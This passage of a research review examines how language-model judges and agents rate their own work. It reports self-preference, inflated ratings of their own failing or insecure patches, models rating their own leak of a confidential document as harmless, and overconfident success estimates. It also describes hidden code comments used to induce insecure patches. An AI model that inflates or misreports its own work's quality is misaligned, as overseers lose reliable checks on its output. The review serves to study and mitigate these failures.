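The first product on the right is unearned credit, the votes a judge gives itself when it should lose. The second is unrecognised merit, the votes it withholds from itself when it should win. Suppose a judge should win 60 of 100 comparisons, and votes for itself with probability 0.9 in those and 0.5 in the other 40. Its unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and its unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so its excess is 0.14. But guessing would also produce the 0.5, so all of the unearned credit might come from guessing rather than from the judge favouring its own work.

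To separate self-preference from poor judgment, researchers can repeat each comparison, keeping the rival's better answer but replacing the judge's own with another model's losing answer to the same question. If the judge votes for the replacement as often as it voted for its own answer, its original votes show poor judgment, not self-preference. Only the difference between the two rates counts as self-preference.

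Researchers applied this control to the models and tasks from several earlier experiments, including those of Panickssery and Chen and their colleagues, across 37,448 comparisons. Only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant, and a finding could remain significant even if the effect became much smaller. The control accounted for 89.6% of the total measured self-preference. The remaining 10.4% was preference that judges showed for their own losing answers but not for the substitutes.

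The table gives some of the results. The middle column is the difference between the other two, in percentage points.

| Task and judge | Votes for its own worse answer | Self-preference after the control | Votes for another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B | 54.1% | 20.0 | 34.1% |
| Mathematics, Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4% | −3.8 | 25.2% |
| Factual knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B | 62.0% | 19.3 | 42.7% |
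| Factual knowledge, Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 23.3 | 42.1% |
| Programming, Qwen2.5-72B | 25.8% | 10.3 | 15.5% |
| News summaries (XSum), GPT-4 | 47.2% | −22.8 | 70.0% |

These rates average the judge's vote probabilities over both orders, while Chen and colleagues counted final verdicts, so the starting figures differ from theirs. The first row is based on only 20 wrong answers. On factual knowledge, where the samples were larger, seven of the eleven judges still significantly favoured themselves. The average preference almost disappeared on mathematics.

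The last row covers the kind of summaries that started this line of research. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each voted for their own worse summaries less often than for the substitutes. This removes the evidence of favouritism in those comparisons, but it is only weak evidence that the models underrate their own work, because the substitutes for GPT-4 came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's even when both lost to the same rival.

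Finding a fair substitute is the hard part of this method, because one wrong answer may be much more persuasive than another. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and later using only models of similar overall accuracy. The conclusions held, although the estimates became noisier. Open-ended tasks such as translation had no answer key, so the researchers used a majority vote of three other language models to decide which response was better. Biases shared by those three models could affect these results.

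The control also changes which models look risky. On programming, Qwen2.5-72B had one of the lowest raw rates of choosing its own wrong code, but the highest rate of all eleven judges after the correction. A builder who selected a reviewer by the raw rate could have picked the model that most favoured its own code.

### Tasks without an answer key

Most self-grading pipelines produce reports, summaries or advice, so evidence from mathematics and multiple-choice questions may not carry over. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings to control for response quality instead. Nine models each answered 596 questions and summarisation requests. Trained annotators, three per response, rated all 5,364 responses on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The nine models also rated the responses.

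The researchers then fitted a regression, a formula that estimates the separate contribution of several factors to a score. Leaving out a small adjustment for each quality, it is

model's score = a + δ + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote it) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + error.

Here a is a constant, δ is the judge's general leniency, and β is how closely its scores follow the human ones. The bonus the judge gives its own work is γ, and the bonus it gives other models in its family is λ. For example, if β = 0.8, γ = 0.25 and the other terms are zero, the judge gives a response that people rate 0.5 a score of 0.40 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it.

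The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses. Two older Claude models showed almost no such bias, and Llama 3 8B was biased against its own responses. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured other models in their own families, which matters for pipelines that use a larger or smaller model from the same developer as an "independent" reviewer.

Human ratings make this design more relevant to ordinary work but also add noise. All three annotators agreed 81% of the time, but agreement beyond chance was low on average (0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect), partly because most responses received high ratings. Noise in the human scores pulls β toward zero, so the regression corrects for only part of the real difference in quality. If a strong model's responses are better in ways the annotators missed, some of that advantage will appear in γ as favouritism.

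Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, studied 20 newer models without using human ratings. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every response to 100 everyday requests on a scale of 0 to 10. If two responses to a request had average scores within 0.25 of each other, the researchers treated them as equally good. Each of the 20 models then compared its own responses with equally good ones from other models, judging each pair in both orders. The researchers measured how often a model chose its own response both times.

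They subtracted a baseline from this rate, calculated on pairs in which neither response was the judge's own. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own response in both orders 74.1% of the time, against a baseline of 43.4%, so its bias was 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own 19.3% of the time, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229. In all, eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral.

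The baseline removes less than Yang and colleagues intend. By their definition, it counts every pair of other models' responses in both directions, so it equals half the rate at which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders. Subtracting it corrects for inconsistency. They present the subtraction as removing general tastes too, but their bias figure still includes a judge's preference for any style it also writes in, such as long answers. That may be the figure a pipeline builder needs, since the reviewer's taste will raise the writer's scores whether or not the reviewer recognises the writer.

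Equal quality is also hard to establish. The two scoring models' ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.66. When three experts grouped deliberately difficult cases by quality, their groupings matched the automatic labels for 79.8% of pairs. These errors could shift the estimate for an individual model, but they don't readily explain why so many models underrate their own work. Subtracting a fixed self-preference bonus from every self-assigned score would make Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias worse.

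### Leniency and self-preference side by side

In most of these experiments, a judge chooses between two answers, whereas the reviewer in a pipeline usually scores a single draft. Leniency toward all answers cancels out in a comparison, but it raises the score of a single draft.

In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven open models that answer questions about images. Each model graded all eleven models' answers, including its own, as right or wrong against a reference answer. The results form an eleven-by-eleven table of judges and answering models. An entry may be high because the answers were good, because the judge was generous, or because the judge favoured that model.

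To isolate the favouritism, Teja and colleagues subtracted the judge's average and the answering model's average from each entry, then added the average of the whole table. Suppose a judge passes 60% of all answers, a model's answers pass 50% of the time across all judges, and the overall pass rate is 50%. Without favouritism, this judge should pass this model's answers 60% of the time. If it passes 63%, the extra 3 percentage points are favouritism.

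All eleven models favoured their own answers, by an average of 2.6 points (range 0.5 to 12.9). Leniency varied much more. The most lenient judge passed 72.0% of answers and the strictest passed 40.4%, a spread of about 32 points. The models' ability varied by about 30 points, so changing the judge could move a score as much as changing the model under test.

Dividing the 32 points by the 2.6 points would exaggerate the contrast, because the first is the gap between two extreme judges and the second is an average. Still, the largest self-preference in the table is well below the spread in leniency. The reference answer probably helped keep favouritism low, because the judges only had to decide whether two answers had the same meaning. A reviewer of a market summary has no such reference, so its preferences can affect its verdict more.

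Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) checked for the same bias among more recent models in *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*. Their agents were under pressure to meet a target, such as a recruitment quota for a clinical trial, that they might be able to reach only by breaking a rule. Four of the tested models also scored the severity of any misconduct from 0 to 5, with 3 or more counting as a violation.

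The table compares each judge's violation rate with the median verdict of the other three judges on the same runs. Negative numbers mean the judge found fewer violations than that median.

| Judge | On its own runs | On other models' runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −2.5 points | +4.0 points | −6.5 points |
| Grok-4.20 | −3.8 points | +3.6 points | −7.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.0 points | −1.5 points | −3.5 points |
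| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 points | −1.5 points | +1.5 points |

Gemini looks the most lenient toward its own runs in the first column, but it is slightly lenient toward every model's runs. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 are each stricter than the other judges on all runs except their own, so their self-preference is larger than the first column suggests. Claude could not be tested for leniency toward its own violations, because the other judges found none in its runs. Each judge scored only about 80 of its own runs, so a gap of 2.5 points is about two runs. Li and colleagues do not treat the differences as statistically tested.

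The verdicts normally excluded a judge's scores for its own runs. Including them would have changed 6 of 318 verdicts (1.9%), all from violation to pass, and left the ranking of models the same. In one clinical-trial run by Grok, for example, GPT-5.5 and Claude gave scores of 4, while Gemini and Grok itself gave 0. The median is 4 (a violation) without Grok's score and 2 (a pass) with it.

This result is reassuring for large panels, where other judges can outvote the model that produced the work. It is less informative about pipelines in which that model is the only reviewer. Even taken alone, though, Grok's verdicts on its own runs were often unfavorable. It classed 59.0% of them as violations, compared with 62.8% for the outside judges.

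### Accepting wrong work from anyone

The largest problem in the next experiment was that the judges tended to accept bad work, whichever model wrote it. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by high-school students, then had all 14 judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. People checked the feedback from six of the models. An earlier project had already covered one of the six, and checking the other five took an estimated 200 hours.

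Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they usually rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Some of the invalid comments suggested incorrect changes, and others described code that wasn't in the student's program. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of the invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%.

Self-preference can't explain most of this, because at least five of the six sets of hand-checked feedback the judge graded came from other models.

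High accuracy can hide such a weakness when most of the work is good. About 92.5% of the checked feedback was valid. A judge that accepts 96% of valid items and 75% of invalid ones would approve 94.4% of all items, only about 2 points more than the share that was valid. Its verdicts would be right 90.7% of the time, while a judge that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time.

The overstatement grows as the work gets weaker, so it would exceed 35 points if only half the feedback were valid. A builder who tests a reviewer only on a strong model's work could miss this.

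The experiment covers one kind of task, and newer models may be stricter. In the image test, where every judge had a reference answer, the strictest judge accepted only 40.4% of answers. Leniency seems to depend heavily on the judge and on what it can check answers against, so one model's acceptance rates shouldn't be used to estimate another's.

### Whether stronger models are fairer

Larger models tended to show more self-preference in the experiments with the substitute control. On factual knowledge, the corrected bias of the Qwen2.5 models rose with each increase in size, from 2.8 points for the smallest model tested to 10.3, 12.9, 17.1 and 19.3. The four Llama models followed a similar pattern, from −12.6 points for the smallest to 23.3 for Llama 3.3 70B. Chen and colleagues also found that stronger models were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong.

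Yet in the image test, the weakest model gave itself the largest bonus, 12.9 points. Yang and colleagues found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's responses and its bias. Of the 13 models that could tell a clearly better response from a worse one at least 80% of the time, six noticeably favoured themselves, four noticeably favoured others, and three were nearly neutral. A model that judges other models' work well may therefore still be biased when judging its own.

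Part of the disagreement comes from what each experiment counts. Chen and colleagues measure behaviour only when the judge's own answer is wrong, and a strong model is wrong less often. Suppose a strong model's answer is worse in 5 of 100 comparisons, and it wrongly picks its own answer in 80% of those, giving 4 bad verdicts. If a weak model's answer is worse in 40 of 100 comparisons, and it wrongly picks its own answer in 40% of those, it gives 16. The strong model is the better judge overall, but it is less likely to catch a given mistake of its own.

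In a self-grading pipeline, a better model should therefore reduce inflation mainly by producing fewer bad drafts. There is much less reason to expect it to get better at rejecting the bad drafts that remain, which may also be the ones users would find hardest to spot.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned at length in writing before giving a verdict. Most pipelines could easily adopt this fix by changing the instructions or using a model that reasons by default.

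Results with the substitute control are less consistent. On factual knowledge, the corrected bias of Qwen2.5-32B fell from 17.1 to 10.3 points when it reasoned first, and the bias also fell for the other four models tested both ways. On mathematics, the bias of Qwen2.5-14B rose from −2.8 points without reasoning to 18.4 with it. The first of these mathematics figures is based on only 28 wrong answers and the second on 122, so chance or a different mix of questions may explain some of the rise. On open-ended requests, Yang and colleagues found that asking for an explanation sometimes raised the bias slightly.

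These results may differ because reasoning helps a judge solve the problem. On a question with a checkable answer, the judge may find that its earlier answer was wrong and so choose it less often, even if its favouritism is unchanged. On an open-ended request, there is often no error to find, and the judge may use the extra text to justify the response it already favoured. None of the experiments tests this explanation directly.

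Yang and colleagues had more success with a more rigid procedure. The judge picked the better of two responses on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity in turn, and the response that won most of the five criteria won overall. This is meant to stop a general preference for one response from raising all of its marks together. Across four models with high self-preference, the procedure cut the bias by 31.5% on average and didn't noticeably weaken their ability to spot clearly better work. Much of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, and the other three improved much less. The method also needs two responses to compare, which a pipeline with a single draft doesn't have.

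### Judges from outside the family, and panels

Using a judge from another developer should remove the extra points a model gives to its own work and to that of other models from the same developer. Based on the evidence here, this would often lower a single score by a few points, and by more for some models. But judges also differ in how leniently they grade. In the image test, switching from a strict judge to a generous one could have raised scores by up to 32 points, far more than removing self-preference would have lowered them.

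A panel can reduce both problems if its members make different mistakes. On 400 conversations, the majority vote of Teja and colleagues' eleven judges agreed with human verdicts 96.0% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. The author's model remained on the panel but had only one of the eleven votes. The gain was larger than in Kohli's test of judging the relationship between sentences, where nine models together did barely better than the best one alone. The reference answers in the image test may again explain the difference, because a judge that can compare an answer with the correct one has less need to rely on beliefs that other models share.

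Judges on a panel can agree closely without being independent. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus*, Song, Zheng and Xu (2026) collected 105,600 evaluations in which three leading models judged the work of 32 others. The judges ranked the 32 models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.99, but their scores on individual outputs had an average correlation of only 0.72 and were least consistent for the best work. A pipeline passes or rejects individual outputs, so the agreement on rankings is little evidence that its verdicts are reliable. Giving judges only the same rubric structure produced 62% of their total agreement. Song and colleagues argue that the judges often base scores on surface features that they all respond to, even when their written critiques look thorough.

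Majority voting also does little to correct leniency if every judge is lenient. In the experiment on student programs, a majority of the 14 judges rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues then tried a minority veto, in which four rejections were enough to fail an item. With this rule, the panel rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback.

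The veto was much better at estimating a model's overall success rate, with a largest error of 2.8 percentage points, against 17.6 for the worst single judge. It missed more than two-thirds of the invalid items, but its mistaken rejections of good feedback offset many of its mistaken approvals in the overall rate. Jain and colleagues reduced the largest error to 1.2 points by correcting for each judge's error rates, much as Rogan and Gladen did for medical tests. The correction required human labels for five of the models.

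## Experiments that hold the work fixed and change its apparent author

Experiments can avoid having to find two equally good pieces of work by using one piece and changing only who appears to have written it. For example, a model might rate a patch (a proposed change to a program's code) once when a user pastes it into a new conversation and once when it appears as the model's own earlier reply. Because the patch is the same both times, differences in quality or style can't explain a difference in rating, although the wording could still matter if a model reacts to its own style only when the text appears in its own turn.

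### The same code in three positions

Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in this way. The models rated work in the same reply that produced it, in a later turn, or in a fresh context. Some of the work was the rating model's own, and some came from other models or people.

The work was mainly of three kinds. The first was patches for real software problems, which the researchers could check by running each project's tests. The second was patches with security flaws. To get these, the researchers hid comments in the code, written as if by its maintainers, that asked for something unsafe, such as an unprotected database query. They kept only the patches in which the model had complied. The third was actions on a simulated computer, such as responding to a scam email or forwarding confidential documents.

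In a fresh context, the model's ratings of the ordinary patches almost perfectly separated those that passed the tests from those that failed, with an AUROC of 0.99. AUROC fell to 0.89 when the model rated its own patches in the reply that produced them, and to 0.92 when it rated them in a later turn. Out of every 100 pairs of one passing and one failing patch, the model misordered about 1 in a fresh context, 11 in the same reply, and 8 in a later turn. Compared with the fresh context, ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones.

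In one setting, a model was five times as likely to mistakenly approve an insecure patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own. Some risk ratings of computer actions reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in which the model rated its own action as the riskier one were five to ten times rarer.

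Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating insecure code and found no consistent change in the bias. It sometimes weakened with longer reasoning, which they think may be because the long reasoning made the exchange look less like the model's own output.

### Tests on other models' work

A builder might check a reviewer by giving it a saved set of patches from another model, placed in the conversation as if the reviewer had written them. Khullar and colleagues found that this kind of test usually misses the problem. In the two formats where AUROC fell to 0.89 and 0.92 on the model's own patches, it was 0.99 on patches from another model. A builder who relied on the saved set would therefore overestimate how well the reviewer ranks its own patches in use.

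The researchers are inconsistent about which models these figures describe. In their text, they describe Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater throughout, but in the caption to the plot of the same results, GPT-5 rates its own code and Claude Sonnet 4 rates GPT-5's code for comparison. The fall from 0.99 to 0.89 holds under either description, because one model rated its own patches in all three formats. But if the caption is right, the comparison with another model's patches also changed the rater, so the difference might arise because Claude is less prone to the bias than GPT-5.

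Better evidence comes from a grid in which many models each rated code from many others. The inflation was concentrated in the cells where a model rated its own code. But ratings also shifted on some of the computer actions, none of which the rating model had taken. When essays by other authors were presented as the model's own, seven of ten models became harsher on average. The models' average shifts ranged from 0.74 points higher to 2.42 points lower. A saved test set can therefore miss the inflation or show the opposite effect.

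Khullar and colleagues tested only short tasks, not long sessions with many turns. They had few cases in which a model had taken a seriously harmful action without a contrived prompt, and they dropped cases in which a model refused to accept that it had taken the action. Only the ordinary patches had test results to check the ratings against. The same-reply test may understate the bias, because the researchers took the work from runs in which nobody had asked for a rating.

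### Telling the model who wrote the work

Moving the text into the model's own turn implies that the model wrote it, but researchers can also tell the model this directly. Khullar and colleagues did so with the insecure patches in fresh contexts, using prompts that attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. A given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of one another on a 10-point scale across these prompts. Moving the patch into the model's own turn changed the ratings much more, so deleting "you wrote this" from a follow-up question won't remove most of the bias.

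Later experiments with explicit labels also mostly found small but nonzero effects. Popov (2026), in *Same Text, Different Filename*, asked Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon to score the writing in documents whose filenames credited different authors. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, gave ten models sets of story ingredients that a model had picked from a fixed list of 200. They labeled the sets either "your own selection" or "another language model", and repeated the test with research proposals.

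| Experiment | Average gain from a "self" label | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues, insecure code | typically under 0.5 on a 10-point scale | under 5% |
| Popov, texts by the judge's own model family | 0.02 to 0.16 on a 0–10 scale | 0.2% to 1.6% |
| Chae and colleagues, research proposals | 0.20 on a 1–10 scale | 2% |
| Chae and colleagues, story ingredients | 0.43 on a 1–7 scale | 7% |

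The story ingredients are the clearest exception. All ten models gave higher scores under the "self" label, whether or not the selection was theirs. Most raised scores for work labelled as their own and lowered them for work labelled as another model's. Without labels, the models showed no general preference for their own selections once Chae and colleagues controlled for quality and for each judge's strictness. The label may have had more influence here because nobody can check whether one set of story ingredients is better than another. The effect was smaller on research proposals, and feasibility scores fell slightly under the "self" label.

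A small average effect can also hide larger effects on single documents. In a first experiment with four texts by Popov, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an exam answer 0.75 points higher when the filename credited Claude instead of a rival model, but scored a book extract 0.56 points lower. Removing author names is therefore still worthwhile, even though it is hard to predict whether a name will raise or lower a score.

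Labels that name a model can also affect scores through that model's reputation. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports that the label "Claude" raised scores whichever model had written the text, and that "Gemini" lowered them with every judge, including Gemini. Since Gemini did not favour text under its own name, tests with brand names reveal little about how a model treats work it believes to be its own.

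### Errors that models correct only in a user's message

Position affects error correction as well as ratings. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, then let the model continue. The tasks ranged from trivial questions, such as which letter comes after A, to multi-step mathematics. If a model corrects the error in only one position, it has the knowledge to fix it in the other but doesn't use it there.

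Tsui calls this gap the self-correction blind spot and defines it as

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply)/(accuracy with the error in the user's message).

On the trivial questions, for instance, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% when it was in its own reply. Its blind spot, the relative drop in accuracy, was 57% (1 − 0.427/0.997). The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%.

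Several changes reduced it:

- Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%, with no training.
- Training one small Llama model on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut its blind spot by 76.0%.
- Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies.

Tsui traces the problem to training data. In five common collections of example answers, the typical answer contained no words such as "wait" or "however", which often introduce a correction. In two collections written by reasoning models, the typical answer contained 30 and 170 such words, respectively. Training on polished answers gives a model few examples of an author stopping to fix a mistake.

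This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that more reasoning didn't reliably reduce self-attribution bias, because the two experiments measured different things. Tsui tested whether models would correct themselves without being told to check their work, while Khullar and colleagues asked models directly for a rating. A model could learn to backtrack during a calculation and still rate its finished work too generously.

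The 64.5% figure comes from errors that Tsui planted to show that models could have fixed them, so it doesn't measure the share of their own mistakes that models miss. In a separate test, Tsui took mistakes that models had made and left uncorrected, and moved them into a user's message. The models then caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of mistakes that a model has the knowledge to catch. The models may have been unable to catch the rest wherever they appeared.

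### Defending an earlier choice

Choice-supportive bias is people's tendency to remember or judge an option more favourably once they have chosen it. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models for the same pattern. One agent chose between two candidates, each described by three good, three bad and three neutral traits assigned at random. A second agent received the decision and interpreted both candidates' neutral traits. GPT-4o then scored how favourable each interpretation was, from −5 to 5.

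Every model interpreted the rejected candidate's neutral traits negatively, and most interpreted the chosen candidate's neutrally or favourably. An unbiased agent should interpret such traits about as favourably for one candidate as for the other. With the wording "was chosen", the averages were 2.30 for the chosen candidate and −1.6 for the rejected one, a gap of 3.9. Changing the wording to "was chosen by you" widened the gap to 5.8.

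Stating authorship explicitly had a clear effect here, as it did with the story ingredients, and both tasks leave a lot of room for interpretation. But about two-thirds of the gap measured with "by you" also appeared without those words, so knowing that a decision had been made, whoever made it, was enough to produce most of the bias. In a pipeline that chooses among drafts, a later agent that knows which draft won may therefore describe it too favourably, even in a fresh context. The 284 people who took the same test had a gap of about 4.3, and many of the models were less biased than that.

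Seeing its earlier answer also makes a model less likely to change it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, then showed it advice supposedly from another model and asked again. In half the trials, they replaced the model's first answer with "xx". The model changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first one was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. When the first answer was visible and the advice was blank, the model never changed its answer. Yet the models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them, so a model reviewing its own work in the same conversation may defend it until someone objects and then give way too easily.

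### Possible mechanisms

The position effect and the small label effect may arise from different processes inside a model. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) measured how uncertain models were about the next word as they read various texts. Llama 3.1 70B was more certain when it read its own text than when it read other models' answers to the same questions. Placing text in the assistant's turn also increased certainty, most of all when the text was the model's own. Khullar and colleagues found inflated ratings under much the same combination of conditions.

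When asked, models could also report whether someone had inserted text into their earlier replies. But Asvin G. and Lindsey found that they did this through a different internal mechanism from the automatic one that changed their certainty. If self-attribution bias depends on the automatic mechanism, a written statement about authorship might barely affect it. This explanation is tentative because the experiment didn't measure ratings, and a model can be certain that a patch is bad.

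Tsui has more direct evidence, though it concerns correction rather than scoring. Tsui found that two small models' internal activity differed consistently depending on whether they read an error in their own reply or in a user's message. Shifting the activity toward the "user" pattern made the models correct more of the errors in their own replies. Adding "Wait" also led to more corrections, but almost entirely without this shift, so at least two processes are involved. The design can't separate the speaker's role from the text's place in the conversation, so Tsui doesn't claim that the models represent authorship itself.

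It is not known whether the generous ratings, the missed corrections and the defence of earlier choices share a single cause. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that models may have learned the habit from human writing. Khullar and colleagues point to training that makes models behave as coherent agents, but they leave the cause to future work. The lack of corrections in training data is the only explanation that researchers in these studies tested by changing the training, and they did so with only one small model.

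### Review in a fresh context

As a remedy, Khullar and colleagues propose moving the work, with whatever record the reviewer needs, into a fresh context for rating. Builders who keep the follow-up format should test it on work that the reviewer's own model has just produced.

*Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) reports no experiment but gives a theoretical reason to expect a further benefit from reviewing a draft in a new conversation. A reviewer that reads the reasoning behind a draft may inherit the mistakes in it, and a new conversation leaves that reasoning out. The argument also shows that approval can be very weak evidence. If a reviewer accepts 99% of wrong answers, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by at most 1/0.99, or about 1.01.

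*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested the remedy on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, each with five planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and reviewed every piece. In the table, recall is the share of planted errors that the review found, and precision is the share of its complaints that matched a planted error. F1 combines the two.

| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
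|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, work and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

A fresh review of the work alone clearly beat a second review in the same session. It had no significant advantage over a single review in the same session and found slightly fewer of the planted errors. Song originally reported an advantage over all three alternatives, but withdrew part of that claim after excluding a run with unreliable records. The remaining records have problems too. They contain no raw model output, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), a follow-up that reuses them, notes that in several runs all 30 files have the same timestamp. The reviews were also in different languages, Korean in the original session and English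 in the fresh ones.

Planted errors may also make the fresh session look less useful than it is. The bias Khullar and colleagues measured was strongest on mistakes the model had made itself, and a planted error may not trigger it. However, Tsui's models caught at most about one in nine of their own natural mistakes, even when those appeared in a user's message. A fresh context can stop a model from accepting an error it can recognise, but finding errors it can't recognise takes a test, a source or a reviewer with different knowledge.

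## Agents' estimates of their own success, checked against tests

A reviewer can greatly overestimate its own model's work even in a fresh context. Kaddour and colleagues measured this on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems whose solutions change an average of 107 lines across about four files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks, and a patch counted as successful if it passed the benchmark's tests. Separate agents running the same model that wrote the patch estimated its chance of success. They could read and search the code, but couldn't run it or see the test results.

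These agents gave estimates at several stages. Before the work, an agent saw only the task description and the existing code. During the work, it also saw the coding agent's steps so far. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch, which is what a reviewer in a pipeline usually sees. In one variant of this final review, the agent was prompted to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

The table shows the average estimates, with AUROC in brackets (0.5 is chance).

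| Model | Tasks solved | Before the work | After the work | After a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

The agents' average estimates after finishing the work were 34 to 55 percentage points too high, and they were little help in telling working patches from failing ones. A pipeline that accepted every patch the standard review rated at 70% or more would have let through 72% of the failing patches. The opposite mistake was much rarer, as only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts, across all the methods, were below 30%.

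### Estimates made before the work

All three models' estimates separated successes from failures slightly better before the work than after it, although the models had less information then. The evidence for this is weak. None of the differences was statistically significant on its own. Claude showed the largest, but its 95% confidence intervals for AUROC overlap, at 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and 0.42 to 0.67 after it. All three differences were in the same direction, but that would happen by chance one time in four.

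Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from the difficulty of the task. One task was to add a dark-mode option to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success because the coding agent might not know the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software qutebrowser relies on. The reviewer who saw the finished patch thought its logic was sound and estimated 82%, but the patch failed. This example fits their explanation, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

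Taking the lower of the two estimates cut GPT's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.42 to 0.32 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.31. Taking the higher one made calibration worse but ranked the patches better, with an AUROC of 0.68 for GPT and 0.65 for Claude. Since most attempts failed, any method that lowers the estimates tends to improve calibration, whether or not it identifies the failures.

### Confidence during the work

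Estimates fell as the coding agents worked. The table gives the averages after 25%, 50% and 75% of each agent's steps.

| Share of steps completed | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| 50% | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| 75% | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |

By the last check, GPT's average estimate was 12 points too high, and Claude's was 10 points too low. Confidence fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed, so the drop is not good evidence that the agents were noticing their mistakes. At every check, the average estimates for the two groups were within 5 points of each other. Claude's confidence fell slightly more in successful runs (46 points) than in failed ones (38 points). A builder who stopped runs when confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many good ones. Gemini may be a partial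 exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work, but the link between its falling confidence and failure was weak enough to be due to chance.

An agent's confidence can also rise as it works. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a related benchmark. After every tool call, they asked the agent in the same conversation how likely it was to succeed. All ten models were overconfident. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident.

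The Sonnet models' estimates were most informative early in their runs. Their confidence rose quickly in runs that would succeed, which improved the ranking. Later it also rose slowly in runs that would fail, and AUROC dropped below its starting value. Several Sonnet models then ranked their work much better when the researchers asked them to reflect on their submitted answers.

Self-attribution bias could explain why confidence rose in one experiment and fell in the other. Barkan and colleagues questioned an agent about steps in its own conversation, while Kaddour and colleagues had another agent check the record for signs of confusion. But the models, tasks and prompts also differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

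### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

In a standard review, the reviewer has to decide whether a patch is correct, which may encourage it to look for reasons to approve the patch. With the bug-finding prompt, the reviewer's task is to look for edge cases, gaps and ways the patch could fail.

One patch was supposed to add a missing identifier to search results in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, by adding one line to the list of fields to fetch. The standard reviewer noted that the line matched the existing entries and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer traced the data further and found that a later function would leave the new field out of the results. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

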